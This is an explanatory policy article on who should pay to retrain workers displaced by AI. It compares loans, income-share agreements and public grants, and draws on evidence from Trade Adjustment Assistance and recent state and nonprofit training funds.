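# Paying for the Retraining of Workers Displaced by AI: Loans, Income-Share Agreements and the Evidence from Trade Adjustment

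## Job loss, retraining and the ways to pay for it

A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the work has disappeared, as when a plant closes, production moves abroad, or a machine takes over the task. The term excludes people who quit or are fired for misconduct. Retraining prepares displaced workers for a different job. Its costs include both the course and the months in which the trainee earns little or nothing. In the United States, the federal government has paid part of these costs for some groups of workers. If artificial intelligence (AI) eliminates many jobs quickly, the total cost will grow, and one proposal is for workers to pay it themselves from their later earnings.

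Displacement is common even without such a shock. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million Americans who, between January 2023 and December 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. In January 2026, about 66 percent of them were working again, 18 percent were unemployed and 16 percent had left the labor force.

### What a lost job costs

Displaced workers lose far more from lower earnings in their new jobs than from missed pay while unemployed, according to the standard study, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). It traced the quarterly earnings of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986. The displaced workers had spent at least six years at one firm and left around the time its workforce shrank by 30 percent or more. The study compared them with workers who stayed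 with a single employer throughout. Five years after leaving, the displaced workers' annual losses still equaled about 25 percent of their 1979 earnings.

The estimated earnings loss depends heavily on the comparison group. Workers who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 earned an average of $21,868 a year in 1974–79 and $19,759 in 1986 (both in 1987 dollars), a drop of about $2,100. Over the same years, average earnings rose by about $3,100 for workers who kept their jobs, and the displaced workers would presumably have had a similar rise had they kept theirs. Jacobson and colleagues therefore put the loss at $5,203 a year, more than half of which is missed earnings growth.

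Two features of the sample affect the estimated loss in opposite directions. About a quarter of the long-tenure workers who left shrinking firms never again had earnings in the state's records. Jacobson and colleagues excluded them all because they could not tell who had moved away and who had stayed jobless. Counting them as having zero earnings would have raised the estimated loss by some 15 percentage points. On the other hand, workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 percent of displacements nationally, and they had the most to lose.

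The same pattern appears in later data. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied long-tenure workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later, these workers earned 16 percent less than a comparison group who had kept their jobs. Unlike most states, Washington requires employers to report hours as well as pay, so the researchers could separate the effect of fewer hours from that of lower hourly wages. Fewer hours accounted for nearly all the loss in the first year, but by the fifth year about 70 percent of it came from lower hourly wages.

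The next job pays less, but usually not because the new employer is a low-paying one. Lachowska and colleagues estimated the premium each employer pays to whoever works there, and found that 70 percent of displaced workers moved to firms with the same premium or a higher one. Lost premiums explained only 17 percent of the fall in hourly wages. More than half came from the loss of a good match, meaning that the worker had been worth more at the old employer than elsewhere. The remaining quarter or so was a direct effect of displacement, which would include lost seniority and any stigma of having been laid off. Unemployment insurance replaces pay for weeks without work, but by the fifth year after displacement, lost hours account for less of the lost earnings than lower wages do. Retraining cannot restore the old match either, and at best gives the worker another way to command a higher wage.

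Losses also vary widely between workers. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examined every firm closure in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 and estimated a separate loss for each worker. The most common outcome was a total loss of about three months' pay over five years. Roughly a quarter of workers had a net gain, while a minority with catastrophic losses pulled the average down. Age, schooling and occupation were weak predictors of who would be in that minority, and people in the same role at the same firm fared very differently. Those who recovered had mostly changed occupation, industry or region immediately. Those who did badly made about as many moves, but later and into unstable jobs.

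Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, are somewhat more hopeful about prediction. They also find that losses vary widely among similar workers, but industry and local labor market conditions explain a good part of the differences between workplaces, and the largest losses fall on people who were already vulnerable. Anyone who lends to displaced workers, or rations grants among them, has to predict who will recover, and this evidence suggests that those predictions will often be wrong.

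### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest American experience of retraining displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the idea to David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who proposed it in 1954 as a member of a government commission on international economic policy. The commission voted it down 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the idea in the Senate and later as president, when he wanted to cut tariffs and argued that workers hurt by the cuts should not bear the full cost. Congress created the program in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

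Officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in roughly the first six years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, and certified the first workers only in November 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Congress then cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Later laws extended the program in 1993 to workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada, and in 2009 to service workers.

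Over these decades the program shifted its emphasis from compensating workers toward training them. Under the 1962 act, a worker could draw an allowance for a year that, together with unemployment insurance, replaced up to 75 percent of the old wage. Workers who enrolled in training could draw it for another 26 weeks. By the program's last years, only workers in training could receive the allowance.

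The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) sets out how the program worked at the end. Certification came first, and it applied to groups. Workers facing a layoff, or their union, their firm or a state workforce agency, filed a petition with the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. If the department certified the group, each member could go to a state agency and claim individual benefits:

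- funding for a training course, along with help from a caseworker and, in some cases, allowances for a job search or a move outside the area;
- a weekly payment equal to the worker's last unemployment benefit, once that benefit had run out and for as long as the worker stayed in approved training, up to 130 weeks for the two combined;
- a tax credit for 72.5 percent of health insurance premiums, until that provision expired at the start of 2022;
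- for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job, half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, with a ceiling of $10,000.

That last benefit is a form of wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. A 55-year-old whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 a year would have received $4,000 a year. Few participants used every benefit. The Congressional Research Service reports that 51 percent received training and 11 percent drew wage insurance in fiscal year 2021.

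TAA was always small relative to the job losses from trade. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Evaluations disagree about how much the training helped them.

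The program lapsed in stages under a 2015 law. New petitions from service workers became ineligible in July 2021, and on July 1, 2022 the Department of Labor had to stop certifying any workers. Congress has not revived the program. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced a renewal bill on March 4, 2026, and it was referred to the House Ways and Means Committee that day. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists no later action.

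The program now serves only workers whom the Department of Labor certified before the cutoff, who keep a lifetime right to training. Americans who lose a job to imports or AI today cannot enter it. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives the example of 1,200 workers from a U.S. Steel facility that closed in 2016, who can still request training at any time. The department requested $28.8 million for the whole program for 2027, compared with an appropriation of $790 million in 2017.

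### Ways to pay for a course

TAA funded training with public grants. There are at least four other ways to pay for training, and they differ mainly in who carries the risk that the course does not lead to a better job.

| Form | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Who loses if the training fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government or a charity | Taxpayers or donors | Taxpayers or donors |
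| Training loan | Lender | Trainee, with any interest | Trainee, who still owes the balance; the lender too, if the trainee defaults |
| Income-contingent loan | Lender, which may be a state or nonprofit fund | Trainee, but only while income is above a threshold | Lender, for whatever the trainee never earns enough to repay |
| Income-share agreement | Training provider or an investor | Trainee, who pays more if earnings are high, up to a cap | Provider or investor |
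| Employer payment | Employer | Employer, or the worker through lower pay | Employer |

A training loan has a fixed balance that the borrower repays on a schedule, regardless of income. The borrower defaults when missed payments breach the contract, and the lender may then demand the whole balance or start collection. An income-contingent loan also has a fixed balance, but payments are due only when income is above a threshold. In US workforce training, lenders often call this an outcomes-based loan when the money comes from a nonprofit, state or private fund. An income-share agreement (ISA) has no balance. The trainee agrees to pay a share of income for a set period, but owes nothing while income is below a threshold and stops paying once total payments reach a cap, which contracts often state as a multiple of tuition.

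Suppose a course costs $10,000 and the financing terms are as follows, all invented but plausible. With a five-year training loan at 8 percent interest, every graduate owes about $203 a month. An ISA takes 10 percent of income for three years from graduates who earn at least $40,000, with total payments capped at $15,000. A graduate who earns $60,000 a year pays $6,000 a year and reaches the cap after two and a half years. One who earns $45,000 pays $13,500 in all. One who earns $35,000 pays nothing, and the obligation ends after three years. Under an income-contingent loan with the same threshold, the graduate on $35,000 also pays nothing for now, but still owes the $10,000 and would have to start repaying it if a job in year six paid enough. The two higher earners repay the $10,000 plus any interest, and neither owes more because of a higher income.

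Employer-paid retraining is a poor fit for displaced workers, since they have just lost the employer who might have paid. It suits a firm that retrains its staff before cutting their old jobs, or one that needs recruits with a particular skill. For people already out of work, the closest equivalent is a sector program, in which a training organization designs the course with employers in one industry, screens applicants and places graduates in jobs there. The employers may or may not contribute money.

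The table covers only the price of the course. A trainee without income support also has to find money for rent, whichever form of funding in the table they use.

### What a course adds

Whoever pays for training will want to know its effect, which is the difference between a trainee's later earnings and what the same person would have earned without the training. Later earnings alone do not show this. In the Department of Labor's results for fiscal year 2025, people who left TAA had median earnings of $11,959 in the second quarter after leaving. Suppose a laid-off machinist finishes a course and earns that amount. If the machinist would have earned $11,000 without the course, it raised earnings by $959 that quarter. If the machinist would have earned $12,500, it lowered them by $541. Researchers cannot observe what trainees would have earned without training, so they estimate it from similar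 people who did not train.

The estimate is wrong when the two groups are not alike. The department gives an example when explaining its own figures. Many of the participants it measured in 2025 had qualified years earlier and joined late, through state outreach, so they had been away from steady work for longer and were probably harder to place. Their results would look poor next to those of recently laid-off workers even if the courses were excellent. A program that attracts the most determined applicants has the opposite bias, which makes its courses look better than they are.

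The training effect also differs from earnings recovery, which is how far a displaced worker's later earnings return to their level before the job loss. Our machinist may have gained $959 a quarter from the course and still earn far less than at the old plant. Full recovery can also happen without training. Hanushek and colleagues did not find large numbers of displaced German workers returning to education, yet a quarter of them came out ahead. A trainee who borrows could therefore repay the loan in full out of wages they would have earned anyway, and be worse off for having taken the course.

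The lock-in effect, meaning the earnings a trainee loses by not working or looking for work during the course, reduces any gain from retraining. This loss can exceed the tuition. The economist Benjamin Hyman, whose research the Washington Center for Equitable Growth summarizes, estimated that TAA trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in income while enrolled. At $959 a quarter, the machinist would need more than two and a half years of work to make that back, before starting to recover the price of the course.

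### The question and three answers

If AI displaces many workers quickly, who should pay for their retraining? One position is that workers can pay for it themselves, so lenders or investors should advance the money and trainees should repay it from their later earnings through loans or income-share agreements. A second is that the public should pay, with grants for the courses and income support during them. A third is that the money would do more good as wage insurance, which gets people back to work sooner and covers part of the difference if their new job pays less than their old one.

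## The case for repaying out of later earnings

### Friedman's proposal

The person who takes a vocational course gets the higher wage that follows. Supporters of repayment conclude that the same person should pay for the course, and argue that a lack of credit prevents them from doing so. Milton Friedman's *The Role of Government in Education* (1955) is the classic statement of this view.

Friedman compared a vocational course to a machine because both cost money now and pay off later. He and the economist Simon Kuznets had estimated that professionals in the 1930s would have needed to earn at most 70 percent more than other workers to cover the cost of their training, including interest. They actually earned two to three times as much. Friedman accepted that greater natural ability explained some of the gap, but far from all of it, and he took the rest as evidence that many capable people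 could not finance the training.

Friedman's explanation was the lack of collateral. A bank that lends money for a building can take the building if the borrower stops paying, but it cannot take a skill, which earns nothing unless its owner chooses to work. Careers also vary widely with ability, energy and luck. Many borrowers with fixed loans would therefore never repay them, and the others would have to make up the difference through higher interest. If a quarter of borrowers repaid nothing, for example, the rest would have to pay back a third more than they had borrowed for the lender to break even. Friedman expected interest rates that high to conflict with usury laws and put borrowers off.

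Businesses with risky prospects raise money by selling shares, and Friedman proposed an equivalent for people. An investor would advance the cost of training in return for a fraction of the trainee's later earnings, and large payments from successful trainees would make up for small ones from the rest. Private investors had rarely offered such contracts. Friedman blamed this mainly on the expense of tracking people and their incomes over many years, and partly on public distaste for a contract he called economically equivalent to "partial slavery."

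He therefore suggested that the government could do it. For each $1,000 advanced, a trainee would pay *x* percent of all earnings above *y* dollars in every future year, along with income tax. The government would set *y* at the average earnings of people without the training, and *x* just high enough for the scheme to pay for itself.

Friedman objected to grants because people who pay nothing for a course have reason to take it even if it adds less to their earnings than it costs. They keep the gain while taxpayers bear the cost, which he called an "arbitrary, if not perverse, redistribution of income."

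This argument fits displaced workers less well than it fits future doctors. Friedman was confident about underinvestment only for occupations that require long training or college. He thought the problem had probably disappeared for occupations that need much less, and most retraining courses are short. But his formula would suit displaced workers in one way. If *y* is set at what people earn without the course, trainees pay only out of income that the course may have added.

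### The modern version

*Lessons Learned* (Holzer and Socolow, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for repayment out of later earnings. Harry Holzer is a former chief economist of the Labor Department, and David Socolow is head of policy at the Social Finance Institute, which published the paper. The institute is part of Social Finance, a nonprofit that sets up and runs training funds of this kind. The paper's tables list Social Finance as an operator of 13 of the 33 programs they describe. Social Finance therefore has a stake in the idea, although Holzer and Socolow are frank about the weaknesses.

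Holzer and Socolow repeat the point about credit and add that public money for training is scarce. About 220,000 adults and displaced workers a year receive training vouchers under the main federal job training law, while 6 million college students receive federal aid. The United States spends roughly 0.1 percent of GDP on training programs, compared with up to 0.5 percent in other rich countries. Federal student loans have generally excluded short courses. A new grant, Workforce Pell, was due to start covering some courses of eight to 15 weeks in July 2026, but only for low-income students at accredited institutions. Between 50 and 70 percent of people who take vocational certificates and similar courses pay with their own money.

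Surveys of trainees partly confirm that access to credit is a problem. In *Income Share Agreements to Finance Short-Term Career Training*, a study for the social-program evaluator MDRC, Azurdia, Kazis and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had signed income-share agreements at four for-profit training providers. At enrollment, 79 percent said paying for the course would have been difficult without the agreement. In another survey, only 28 percent named the financing as their main or second reason for enrolling.

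Repayments can also fund later trainees. Cornell, Apici and Lewis (2025), who work at Social Finance, tell donors in *The Reinvesting in Nursing Education and Workforce Fund (ReNEW Fund)* that their money will reach more people through a nursing loan fund than through scholarships. How many more depends on the share of the money that trainees repay. A $10 million fund that gives grants can train 1,000 people at $10,000 each. If trainees instead repay 60 percent, the fund can train another 600, then 360, and eventually 2,500 in total, ignoring administrative costs. If they repay 90 percent, the total is 10,000.

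However, the extra places open up slowly because trainees repay over several years. After a sudden wave of layoffs, this fund could train 1,000 people at first, the same number as it could with grants.

Supporters also expect repayment to improve the courses. A funder who gets money back only when trainees earn well has a reason to check the courses it pays for, and Holzer and Socolow describe low repayments as an early warning that a course is not working. They note in a footnote that training providers share this incentive only if their fees depend partly on how trainees do. If the funder pays in full at enrollment, the provider keeps its whole fee even when graduates fail to find work.

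Repayments are also an imperfect measure of course quality. Some graduates earn enough to owe money and still do not pay, and others would have earned as much without the course. A funder can raise its repayment rate by choosing better courses or by turning away applicants who look risky. Holzer and Socolow acknowledge the second possibility, known as cream skimming.

### How an income-share agreement works

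The four providers in the MDRC study taught information technology, software engineering, diesel repair and clinical research management. Their courses lasted from five to 23 weeks and cost between $8,750 and $35,000. The UP Fund, a $50 million fund that Social Finance launched in 2019, financed the agreements. As Azurdia and colleagues describe them, the contracts had six main terms:

- The income threshold ranged from $30,000 to $50,000 a year.
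- The income share was 9 or 9.5 percent at three of the providers. The diesel school instead charged a fixed sum of between $150 and $317 a month, depending on income and on whether the trainee had also financed a set of tools.
- The maximum duration ranged from three to six years.
- The payment cap was either 1.3 or 1.5 times the amount financed.
- The grace period is the time after the course before payments can begin, up to six months.
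- Annual reconciliation is a yearly check of the trainee's actual earnings. The trainee sends in proof of income, and the company that collects the payments works out whether the trainee has paid too much or too little.

If trainees do not send in proof of income, the collecting company assumes that they earn the standard salary for the industry they trained in and that their pay rises by 10 percent a year. An unemployed graduate who does not send proof can therefore receive a bill when nothing is due.

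Azurdia and colleagues illustrate the terms with two invented learners. Each signs a $20,000 agreement with a 9 percent income share, a six-year duration, a $45,000 earnings threshold and a cap of 1.3 times the amount financed, or $26,000. Learner A first passes the threshold in the second year, earning $50,000 and paying $375 a month. Learner A then earns less than the threshold for two years and pays nothing, resumes payments for the last two years, and has paid a total of $13,950 when the contract ends. Learner B earns more than $45,000 throughout and reaches the $26,000 cap during the fourth year, which implies average earnings of over $72,000.

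Learner A pays $6,050 less than the amount financed, and Learner B pays $6,000 more. B's extra payments almost cover A's shortfall, as Friedman intended, and the funder gets back $39,950 of the $40,000 it advanced. An investor would need a few more people like Learner B, because this total leaves nothing to cover administration or to compensate for the years spent waiting for repayment.

In this example, the 9 percent applies to all earnings once the trainee passes the threshold. A trainee earning $44,000 owes nothing, but one who gets a raise to $46,000 owes $4,140 a year and ends up $2,140 worse off before tax. A trainee has to earn more than about $49,450 to be better off than someone just under the threshold.

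In Holzer and Socolow's tables, the percentages instead apply only to earnings above the threshold, as in Friedman's formula. On that basis, Learner A would have owed $450 in the second year instead of $4,500. Payments under two contracts described as "9 percent above $45,000" can therefore differ tenfold.

The threshold also differs from Friedman's *y* because it does not depend on what the trainee would have earned without the course. Suppose a laid-off office manager could find a job at $50,000 immediately, but takes a course first and then finds one at the same pay. The course has not raised the manager's pay, yet the agreement in the example still costs the manager $4,500 a year. Holzer and Socolow found no program among their 33 that bases payments on wage growth, and they recommend that funders consider it.

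### How an outcomes-based loan differs

An outcomes-based loan also has an income threshold, but the trainee owes a fixed balance. One example is the ReNEW Fund, which Western Governors University, a nonprofit online university, created with Social Finance to lend to its nursing students. Students can borrow up to $20,000 a year at zero interest for the last two years of the degree, and those earning less than $60,000 do not have to make payments, according to the university's *ReNEW*.

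The average loan was $33,496 in July 2026. Repaid over five years, that is $558 a month, whether a nurse earns $60,000 or $90,000. Under an ISA with a 9 percent share, a nurse would pay $450 a month on the lower salary and $675 on the higher one. The fixed payment is easier to understand and budget for, but harder on a borrower just over the threshold.

Under the terms in Ascent's *Zero Percent Private Education Loan*, borrowers earning under $60,000 must request a deferment and renew it every three months, submitting documents each time. Otherwise, their payments remain due. The fund has indicated that it will forgive any balance left at the end of the term for borrowers who have made the qualifying payments.

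Forgiveness makes such a loan resemble an ISA for low earners. The main remaining difference is for high earners, who, at zero interest, never repay more than they borrowed. That is better for them, but it removes the extra money meant to cover other people's shortfalls. If Learner B's payments had stopped at $20,000, the funder in the MDRC example would have recovered $33,950 of its $40,000. A zero-interest fund that forgives some balances will therefore shrink with each round of lending unless employers, donors or taxpayers add money.

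### Terms in practice

Holzer and Socolow chose their 33 programs from as many as 300 that existed by 2023, to illustrate the range of designs. The 33 include degree courses as well as job training.

| Type of program | Number | Average maximum duration | Median income threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAs from nonprofit operators | 11 | 8.7 years | $45,000 |
| ISAs from for-profit operators | 9 | 3.2 years | $42,500 |
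| Outcomes-based loans, all nonprofit | 13 | 4.7 years | $43,500 |

The long average for nonprofit ISAs comes largely from agreements for bachelor's and law degrees, which can run up to 20 years. Social Finance's five agreements for shorter courses lasted three to six years. For-profit operators took a larger share of income over a shorter period, mostly 15 percent or more for two to four years, with caps from $15,000 to $85,000. Across all the programs, payments were typically 10 to 15 percent of earnings above the threshold. Eight of the 13 loans charge no interest.

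Operators have been moving from ISAs to loans. Nine of the 20 ISA programs in the tables had ended by 2023, and ten of the 13 loan programs began in 2021 or later. Holzer and Socolow give two reasons. Regulators had not settled how to treat ISAs, whereas established consumer protection rules cover contracts labeled as loans. Trainees also found income-based payments confusing, and several loan programs now charge a flat monthly amount instead.

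The subjects changed too. Eight of the nine for-profit ISA programs taught software development or computer science. The newer loans mostly finance training for jobs in nursing and other health care, the skilled trades and teaching.

### Programs in which employers or states pay

In nine of the 33 programs, employers help repay the loans of trainees they hire. At ReNEW, a participating hospital pays the fund a fee when it hires a graduate and further fees at milestones over the next three years. The fund puts this money toward the nurse's debt or pays it out as an incentive, and also uses it to finance new students. A nurse who leaves early takes over the remaining payments. Western Governors University's *Your Sustainable Nursing Workforce Pipeline* presents the arrangement to hospitals as a saving, since replacing a bedside nurse costs more than $60,000 on average and the average loan is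 about $33,500. Western Governors University (2025) announced in May that Central Health, in Austin, Texas, was the first employer to join.

South Carolina's BOLD (Better Outcomes, Less Debt) program began because its lender, the nonprofit South Carolina Student Loan, was turning away applicants with weak credit. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, a student signs an agreement with a hospital, sometimes two years before graduating, and the lender then makes the loan without a credit requirement. The promise of a job in effect replaces collateral. For each full year that the graduate works at the hospital, it pays off a percentage of the principal and interest. In some cases, it might pay $25,000 in all. South Carolina Student Loan's *BOLD Career Pathways for Employers* adds that employers set the years of service and the amount they will pay.

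Employers are also easier to collect from, because they know exactly what they pay the worker. Operators told Holzer and Socolow that they recover more money when the employer pays. But the arrangement has drawbacks for the worker. In economic theory, employers recover some of the cost by offering lower wages, and a nurse with two years of service left has a strong reason not to quit.

These programs also reach few displaced workers as currently designed. ReNEW accepts only low-income students in the last four terms of a nursing degree. South Carolina Student Loan recommends BOLD to people with less than two years of study left. That would include someone about to start a short certificate course, but only if an employer wants to hire people who complete it. Employers pay where they cannot find enough staff, so this model would help after mass layoffs only if other industries were still short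 of workers.

States have also set up funds. New Jersey started its Pay It Forward program in 2022 with state money and matching corporate donations. The program's *New Jersey Pay It Forward Program FAQ* sets out the original terms. The loans carry no interest or fees. Borrowers pay 10 percent of their income above 150 percent of the federal poverty line, but only if they earn at least $12,000 above that threshold. In August 2022, a single person started paying at $32,388 a year, and a person in a household of four at $53,625. The state forgives whatever remains after five years if the loan is in good standing.

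New Jersey calculates payments only on income above a base amount, so it largely avoids the sudden jump in the MDRC example. At the 2022 figures, a single borrower earning $45,000 would have paid about $205 a month, compared with $338 under the 9 percent agreement. The program is also part grant, because students received a living stipend of $375 or $500 a month that they never had to repay. Maryland's newer fund instead lends students up to $500 a month for living expenses, and up to $12,000 in total, according to the Office of the Governor of Maryland.

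These funds are still small. Social Finance, which helps run the New Jersey program, reports just over 525 learners as of March 2026, fewer than half the 1,200 workers in the Department of Labor's example of a single U.S. Steel closure. New Jersey has also added money to the fund in five consecutive years, so repayments alone do not yet sustain it. At least 24 states have considered similar programs, and high start-up costs were among the obstacles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A new student loan program emerges* (2025). A study in Illinois found that a fund open to everyone would take billions of dollars.

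### If AI makes the new skill obsolete

Holzer and Socolow also apply the argument to AI. They worry that workers may retrain for skills that AI soon makes obsolete, and then have to retrain again. Workers with an ordinary training loan would still owe the full balance, while those with an ISA or an outcomes-based loan would stop paying if they no longer earned enough from the new skill. This advantage matters more the harder it is to predict which jobs will last.

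However, the protection depends on the worker's total income, not on whether the skill is still worth anything. Azurdia and colleagues note that payments are due on income from any job or industry. Suppose someone retrains as a programmer, loses that job to AI and becomes a warehouse supervisor earning $46,000 a year. Under the agreement in the MDRC example, this person would owe $4,140 a year for a skill they no longer use. Neither contract refunds earlier payments or makes up for the wages lost during the course.

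When a worker stops paying, someone else bears the loss. Holzer and Socolow acknowledge that investors may earn less than they expected, and that pay-it-forward funds may have less to lend to the next trainees. If AI devalues a whole occupation, many of a fund's borrowers could stop paying at the same time.

Fund managers try to limit this risk by choosing occupations carefully. Kirstin Hill, Social Finance's president, said in an article carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, that such programs should look for credentials in "enduring demand." Most funds therefore cover only certain professions, such as nursing. The faster AI changes the labor market, the harder it is to predict which professions will stay in demand, and the fewer courses a cautious fund will finance.

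## The case for public grants with income support

A training fund can turn away applicants whose prospects look poor. The government still bears much of the cost of their job loss, because it pays their unemployment benefits and loses the taxes they used to pay. Supporters of public funding argue that the government should also pay for retraining, along with rent and food during the course.

### Why taxpayers should pay

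One argument for grants is fairness. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth traces it to the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1939 that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs, compensate those who lost income, and leave nobody worse off. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an insurer automates its claims department, and this benefits the insurer's owners and customers by $10 million a year but costs the former claims processors $3 million a year in earnings. The owners and customers could make up the whole loss and keep $7 million. If the processors instead borrow to retrain, they pay for a change that mostly benefits other people.

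By itself, this argument supports compensation in any form. It would justify sending workers $3 million in checks as much as it would justify a retraining program, so the case for retraining still depends on whether it raises earnings.

Compensation may also make economic change easier for voters to accept. The center cites Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which found that voters punished the incumbent party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The reaction was stronger where officials had denied TAA to a greater share of workers. In 2016, counties with higher TAA approval rates gave Donald Trump a slightly lower share of the vote, according to Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You.

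Governments can also bear risks that would bankrupt a training fund, such as AI taking over the occupation that most of the fund's borrowers trained for. A government can spread the loss across taxpayers in every occupation and, by borrowing, over decades.

Living costs during retraining are often higher than tuition. Suppose a six-month course costs $10,000 and the trainee needs $2,500 a month to live on. A loan that covers only tuition leaves the trainee to find another $15,000. Unemployment insurance covers part of this for some people, but Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns that the system will exclude millions of workers whom AI may affect unless policymakers change the rules. Many Americans also get health coverage through their jobs, and the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls health insurance the main obstacle to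 a long-term unemployment program.

It is harder to show that living costs keep more people out of training than tuition does. TAA paid for both, and many workers still declined to train, some because they could not find a good course or doubted that training was worth their time. Most trainees in the MDRC survey said they would have struggled to pay for the course without an income-share agreement, which suggests that tuition matters too. But the survey covered only people who enrolled, and who had therefore found a way to cover their living costs, so it missed anyone kept out by those costs.

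Finally, the treasury gets some of its money back. If a course raises a worker's earnings by $5,000 a year and the worker pays 20 percent of the increase in tax, the government collects an extra $1,000 a year. It would recover the $25,000 in the example after 25 years, or sooner if the worker also claims fewer benefits. Income tax resembles an income-share agreement that covers the whole population, since people pay more when they earn more.

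### What exists now

Current programs could reach only a small share of displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1.1 million long-tenure workers who lose their jobs in an average year. Even if all 220,000 federal training vouchers a year went to these workers, only one in five would get one.

Workforce Pell grants for short courses have been available since July 2026. The 2025 law that created them requires courses to have completion and job placement rates of at least 70 percent. It is too early to know how the courses affect earnings, because the first students have had only a few months to finish and find work.

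Limiting grants to low-income students may exclude some displaced workers, because federal student aid forms normally use income from two years earlier, when a laid-off worker may still have had a good salary. Colleges can adjust the figure after a job loss, but they do so case by case.

Grants for short courses also pay for some training that people would have bought anyway. Most people who take such courses already use their own money. Suppose 100 people each receive a $10,000 grant, and 60 of them would have paid for the course themselves. The government spends $1 million to add 40 trainees, or $25,000 per added trainee. The waste is probably smaller among people who have just lost their pay, and limiting grants to low-income students reduces it further. But stricter limits exclude more people who need help.

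The largest new source of private money is RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. It launched in June 2026 with more than $500 million, as Boak (2026) reports in *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group*. The group is starting with programs in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and is too new to have shown any effect on earnings. Raimondo does not expect bold action from Congress in the next few years, but hopes it will later copy what works in the states. So even if the programs succeed, most displaced workers would have to wait for Congress to act.

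### Proposals for a larger program

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's March 2026 paper draws three principles from TAA's failures:

- **Commitment** means money that keeps pace with job losses. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative funds every year, so they could not build up a permanent staff.
- **Speed** means a deadline for approving help after a layoff, and services that start beforehand where possible.
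- **Agency** means giving workers coaching and a real choice about what to do next. The center does not think large vouchers alone would achieve this, given the poor record of weakly regulated for-profit schools.

The meatpacker Armour & Company provides an older example of agency. In the 1960s, unions and employers in several industries negotiated "automation funds" to help displaced workers, run jointly by labor, management and outside experts. Armour's fund struggled at first, then improved its mix of retraining, relocation and other help. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes going further by having unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining services.

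The center's principles do not include benefit amounts or a budget. It followed them in November with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), which argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job losses does not justify delay.

A more detailed proposal from the Century Foundation, a think tank, around 2019 would open TAA to people who lose jobs to technology or to major changes in government policy. They could draw at least 52 weeks of extended unemployment benefits whether or not they retrained, and another 52 weeks to complete a course. The program would also help with child care and transportation. People within two years of retirement could draw benefits for two years without training. At an assumed $400 a week, two years of benefits would cost $41,600 per worker, not including tuition.

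Congress has considered much smaller sums. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly to improve data collection and support training. A Democratic proposal would have authorized up to $90 million in Labor Department grants for the workers most affected by AI, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, which Senator Dick Durbin and others introduced in February 2026, would provide $40 million a year in grants for displaced workers through 2031. The bill's training pilots could pay for stipends and support services as well as courses (Congress.wiki, 2026).

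The table shows how many people each of these sums could support at $25,000 per person, as in the earlier example, if all the money went to trainees.

| Source of money | Amount | Trainees at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE US | $500 million in total | 20,000 |
| Democratic proposal of 2025 | Up to $90 million for one year | 3,600 |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | $40 million a year | 1,600 a year |

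A program for today's displaced workers would cost nearly $14 billion a year if half of the 1.1 million displaced annually took training, roughly the share of TAA participants who did so in 2021. That is less than 0.05 percent of US GDP, but about 17 times what Congress gave TAA in 2017. A wave of AI layoffs would raise the cost just as the government was losing tax revenue from the same workers.

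The most ambitious of the bills is the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21. It would create a temporary fund to pay for individual training accounts, limited transition assistance for workers, and partnerships that train people for particular industries. Employers could receive grants to keep workers or move them into new roles, if they consulted workers and reported on what they did.

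### Proving that AI took the job

TAA workers often waited months or years between being laid off and getting help, partly because officials first had to investigate whether foreign competition was to blame. An equivalent test for AI would be harder because imports leave customs records, while a company can adopt AI by buying a software subscription. If a call center introduces a chatbot in the same quarter that it loses a major client, then lays off 40 of its 100 employees, nobody can say which of the 40 lost their jobs to the chatbot.

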